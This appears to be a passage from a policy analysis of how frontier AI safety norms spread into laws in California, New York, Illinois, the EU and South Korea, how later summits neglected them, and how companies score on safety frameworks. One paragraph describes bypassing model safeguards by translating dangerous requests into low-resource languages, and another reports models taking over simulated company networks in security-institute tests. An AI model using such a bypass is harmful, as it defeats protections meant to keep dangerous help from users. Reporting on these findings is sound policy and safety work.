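Developers face similar core duties in Europe, California, New York and Illinois. One possible explanation is the "Brussels effect", the legal scholar Anu Bradford's term for the way EU rules spread abroad. The EU market is so large that companies often find it cheaper to follow its rules everywhere. Their home governments then have less reason to resist similar rules.

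The Brussels effect doesn't explain the American laws very well. California's legislators passed SB 1047, which required a safety protocol, before the EU's experts had published the first draft of the Code. The American compute threshold came from President Biden's executive order, which CSIS calls the first internationally influential document on governing frontier AI. The Brussels effect explains South Korea's law better, because the law's overall design is closer to the AI Act's.

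CSIS thinks the texts evolved together because the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing one of the groups that drafted the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another group and co-wrote California's expert report. State legislators coordinated their bills. The same philanthropists funded some of the campaign groups that took part in both Europe and America. So few companies build frontier models that legislators everywhere heard from largely the same ones.

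A more sceptical explanation is that legislators wrote down what companies were already doing. This fits SB 53's central duty but doesn't explain everything in the laws. The Seoul commitments set no deadlines for reporting incidents and don't mention whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which surveyed companies in the spring, records that OpenAI had no written rule requiring it to notify any outside body. Legislators also didn't adopt everything that most leading companies had put in writing. Nine of the twelve frameworks that METR examined state conditions for halting a release, but no legislature has imposed a release ban of its own.

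The laws also influence the companies. As the American and European deadlines approached, five leading developers published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules.

The two better explanations are compatible. Similar wording reached so many texts because the same participants worked on them. Much of what survived the opposition was already practice at leading companies, so few powerful groups opposed it.

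The similar AI laws in California, New York and Illinois are not independent evidence that the norm they share is a good one. Francis Galton raised this problem in the 1880s, after an anthropologist had compared marriage customs in hundreds of societies and counted each society as a separate case. Galton asked how many of them had copied their neighbours. New York's legislators replaced most of their bill with a version of California's SB 53, and Illinois's legislators started from the same text, so the three laws are closer to one case than to three in explaining why they are alike. CSIS suspects a "lock-in effect", in which the passage of SB 53 quickly drew New York's bill and one in Massachusetts closer to it.

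South Korea and China are more independent, though not completely, since both took part in the summits. Both adopted the duties to assess and mitigate risk but not the duty to publish a framework, which the EU's Code also weakened. The case for a global baseline is therefore good for assessment and mitigation but much weaker for publication, where it rests mainly on the American states. This gap is serious because outsiders need the published framework to check whether a company is assessing and mitigating risk.

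### Which conditions matter

Precise wording helps a norm get into a bill, but it doesn't ensure that the norm becomes law. The Seoul promise to write and publish a framework fits into one sentence, and California's legislators copied it almost unchanged. They could not have copied Bletchley's "particularly strong responsibility" for safety in the same way, because nobody could say what would count as a breach. The promise to hold back a model that can't be made safe is about as easy to copy as the promise to publish a framework, and legislators in California and New York both passed versions of it. California's governor vetoed the bill, and New York's had the clause removed.

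In the American cases, a bill's closeness to existing company practice better predicts whether it passes. SB 1047 went well beyond that practice and failed, while SB 53 stayed close to it and passed. In Britain, however, existing practice worked against a law, because companies already let the government's institute test their models. Existing practice seems to help a law most where the law would force lagging companies to match the leading ones, and least where the government benefits from the voluntary arrangement.

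Supporters of a defeated proposal also need another legislature where they can try again. Supporters of an annual audit could turn to Illinois after losing in California and New York, while British campaigners have only one parliament, and there is no government bill on frontier models. The audit is the clearest example of a norm that grew stronger through repeated argument, but it is only one issue in one country.

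It is too early to say much about the power to update thresholds, because neither the European Commission nor the Korean government is known to have used it to cover a model that the original threshold missed. The power alone is not enough, since a government that wants its own companies to catch up, as South Korea's does, has little reason to lower the threshold.

Incidents have had less effect on legislation than on officials who already had powers or could act quickly. All three state laws were enacted before the Hugging Face attack became public, and South Korea passed its statute without any comparable emergency. Among officials, the White House responded to Mythos, and the European Commission and California's attorney general responded to the Hugging Face attack.

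Another condition is leverage over AI companies, which California and the EU have and Britain largely lacks. Leverage doesn't guarantee a strict law, as California's SB 53 shows, but a government without it can more easily justify delaying legislation.

The plausible conditions for success outnumber the independent cases, so nobody can confidently separate the effects of each condition. California's two bills remain the best comparison.

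### Where adoption stalls

The Californian veto delayed a law by only a year, although it had looked like the most complete defeat. The bill's supporters learned from Governor Newsom's written reasons which objections they had to answer. The German constitutional court had helped legislators in a similar way when it ruled against letting foreigners vote.

A postponement can be harder to overcome than a refusal because it can leave campaigners with no clear set of objections to answer. The British government promised binding rules in July 2024 but had still not introduced a frontier AI bill 29 months later. Ministers never formally rejected a text, and their reasons for delay kept changing.

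The threat of federal preemption helped to stop bills in Utah and Florida, where the president's party controlled the legislature, but California, New York and Illinois went ahead. If Congress did preempt the state laws, the damage would depend on what replaced them. Even under a fairly strong federal statute, supporters of an audit requirement could no longer pursue it in the states.

Other delays come after a law has passed. South Korea suspended most fines for at least a year. Illinois gave developers until 2028 to hire auditors, and the EU's duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Short grace periods are reasonable, since companies need time to hire people and regulators need time to learn the job. But they are more worrying in AI than in most fields because the models may change completely in the meantime.

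A high compute threshold can have the same effect as a grace period with no end date. In May 2026, Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10²⁶ operations, xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, so CSIS concluded that California's main duties would reach only xAI and OpenAI. This is probably too pessimistic, since Anthropic has written a compliance framework for the law even though none of its models was on the list. Still, an outsider who can't see a company's training records would struggle to prove that it was wrongly claiming exemption.

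Enforcement of these duties can also stall because no one brings a claim. Private citizens can't sue under SB 53, and developers often prefer to settle matters quietly with officials.

### The later summits

The duties in the Seoul commitments haven't changed since May 2024. The British government's page for the commitments lists one update since then, which added signatories in February 2025. If national changes were feeding back into the shared norms, outside evaluation or deadlines for reporting incidents should have started to appear in the international texts.

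Governments had two good opportunities to revise them. The first was the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, by which time companies were supposed to have published their frameworks. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley summit's declaration, 14 in Seoul's and 6 in Paris's. The Paris statement dealt more with sustainability, human rights and inclusion.

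Australia's government still presented the Paris statement as building on the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. The United States and Britain declined to sign, for almost opposite reasons. The American vice-president warned that excessive regulation would hold back innovation, while Britain complained that the text was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security.

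The second opportunity was the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. By then the EU's Code was finished and SB 53 was in force, so delegates had detailed national rules to draw on, but they did not use them. The declaration doesn't contain the word "safety", though it calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). A text could impose safety duties under another name, but this declaration contained no concrete commitments.

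In New Delhi, thirteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages and cultures. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, who said that people had discussed loss of control and other risks "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". The official outcome did not include those risks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech.

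National revisions have therefore not changed the shared commitments, and the summits didn't repeal them. The governments moved on to other subjects, which is harder to classify than an open attack. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann study norms that people argue over, but a norm can also fade because the governments that promoted it stop mentioning it.

The code of conduct from the G7's Hiroshima process, one of the original texts, gained a reporting system in February 2025. Companies answer a long questionnaire covering seven areas of safety and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have submitted reports, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have not. The system makes it easier to check whether companies follow the code, but adds no duties to it.

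Most substantive revision has passed from one legislature to another. New York and Illinois copied California, and members of Congress copied all three. Legislators now start from California's SB 53 and have to explain their departures from it, which gives it some of the authority that Benhabib expects an original text to have. This works well enough within the United States, but a legislator in Nairobi has no particular reason to start from a Californian statute, and the summits have not given her a better starting point.

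### Who was missing

Brazil and India endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but not the leaders' declaration at Seoul, which South Africa and China did not endorse either. None of the twenty companies that have now made the Seoul commitments is from India, Latin America or Africa. The most precise norms therefore came from the narrowest group of countries and companies.

The New Delhi summit reversed this. Singh and colleagues list 92 countries behind its declaration, including China, Russia, Britain and the United States. More governments could accept this text than any other, but it also required the least of developers. Blaming the newcomers for this would be unfair, because American policy had changed by then and the Paris summit, led by mostly the same rich countries as before, had already moved away from safety.

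India's position shows why its absence from Seoul mattered. Its government's November 2025 guidelines relied mainly on existing law and voluntary measures, though they also proposed a national database of AI incidents. At the summit, India put access to computing power, local languages and public services first, which is sensible for a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere. Even so, the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI proposed a shared set of tools for testing AI systems, especially for the Global South.

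The language promise could also have improved the safety norm. Researchers showed in 2023 that users could bypass a model's safeguards by translating a dangerous request into a language with little training data. A company that tests its safeguards only in English will miss this weakness. Someone from a country with dozens of such languages might have raised the problem at Seoul, where companies promised to test for severe risks. The language promise made in New Delhi was instead about reliability and inclusion, and was not linked to weapons or cyberattacks.

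### What companies do under the norms

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that have published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM has summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

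The Midas Project, one of three groups that have tried to judge the substance behind these documents, runs the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which checks each part of the promise separately. In February 2025, it announced that most of the original sixteen companies had missed at least one part (The Midas Project, 2025). CSIS reports that more recent grades are a B– for Anthropic and a C or worse for the other leading developers.

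SaferAI, a risk management nonprofit, assesses only the frameworks themselves. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores zero on any criterion its framework doesn't mention, and loses marks for phrases such as "we may consider". The median score was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, so most could improve a great deal just by copying their competitors.

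For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. The experts graded only the areas they knew and chose their own weights, and the institute averaged the results.

| Company | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | Index grade, July 2026 | SaferAI score, 2025 |
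|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed, framework published | Signed | C+ | 34% |
| OpenAI | Signed, framework published | Signed | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Signed, framework published | Signed | C | 20% |
| Meta | Signed, framework published | Refused | D+ | 21% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed, no framework | No public position | D– | Not scored |
| Alibaba | Not signed | No public position | D– | Not scored |
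| xAI | Signed, framework published | Signed the safety chapter only | F | 16% |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | No public position | F | Not scored |
| Mistral | Signed, no framework | Signed | F | Not scored |

The scores are only a rough guide. SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately demanding, and its researchers can't tell a well-designed process from a bad one that the company describes clearly. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the percentages here describe the frameworks as they stood in 2025.

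The index relies heavily on what companies choose to disclose. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, which is a political position more than a safety practice. The 2026 edition added indicators on military use and major incidents, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct.

Despite these limits, both ratings put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, and neither gives any company a good score. Mistral's result also shows the effect of the EU's concession on publication. Mistral has signed the Code but doesn't have to publish a full framework, so outsiders can't tell whether it has good precautions or none.

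The hardest promise companies made in Seoul was to stop if a model can't be made safe. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system began to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

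Competition is more likely to be the main cause of this than legal enforcement, though enforcement might have contributed. SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. But Stelling and colleagues assessed texts from 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and found that several frameworks already measured risk against competitors' conduct.

Whatever the cause, a conditional pause contests the validity of the promise to stop, and not just its details, under the test for disputes over AI safety norms. If every developer will stop only when the others do, none has to stop first, so the promise binds nobody in the situation it was meant for. The duty to write a framework is much stronger, since most signatories comply and outsiders still criticise those that don't.

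One good counterexample is Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos in April 2026, which was roughly what the Seoul text calls for. As CSIS points out, no authority could have forced Anthropic to do this, and another company might have decided differently.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that a company can complete every safety procedure and still drift towards disaster. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, engineers had seen seal damage on earlier flights, and managers treated each safe return as evidence that the damage was acceptable. An AI developer could treat each uneventful release the same way. The paper studies three famous failures, so it can't show how often such drift ends in disaster. Their argument is still a reason not to rely on audits that check only whether a company followed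 its own rules.

### Laws and capabilities on the same calendar

The companies made their commitments at Seoul on 21 May 2024, and Newsom signed SB 53 a little over 16 months later, on 29 September 2025. That is quick for a legislature, especially since the period included a veto and an expert inquiry. The law took effect 19 months after the Seoul commitments, and the first audits in Illinois will come more than three and a half years after them.

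AI systems have changed faster than that. In April 2026 a model, Claude Mythos Preview, took over a small, weakly defended test network at the UK AI Security Institute for the first time. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. That network was hardened and had no deliberate weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

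In this test, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real company with an alert security team would be harder to attack. But the same institute ran both tests, and the move from its easy network to its hardest took eight months, half the time between Seoul and the signing of SB 53.

SB 53 makes developers set and follow their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities instead of listing those capabilities itself, so the comparison is less damning for the law than it looks. OpenAI rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. California can therefore hold the company to precautions for an ability that no model had shown when Newsom signed the law. A statute with a fixed list of forbidden capabilities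 would have become outdated much sooner.

The parts of the system that follow a fixed schedule are more likely to fall behind. A change as large as the one in 2026 could happen entirely between two of the annual framework reviews that California and the EU's Code require. California's first official review of the law's definitions is not due until 1 January 2027. When delegates last met, in New Delhi, no model had yet beaten even the institute's weakest network, and the next summit is due in Geneva in 2027.
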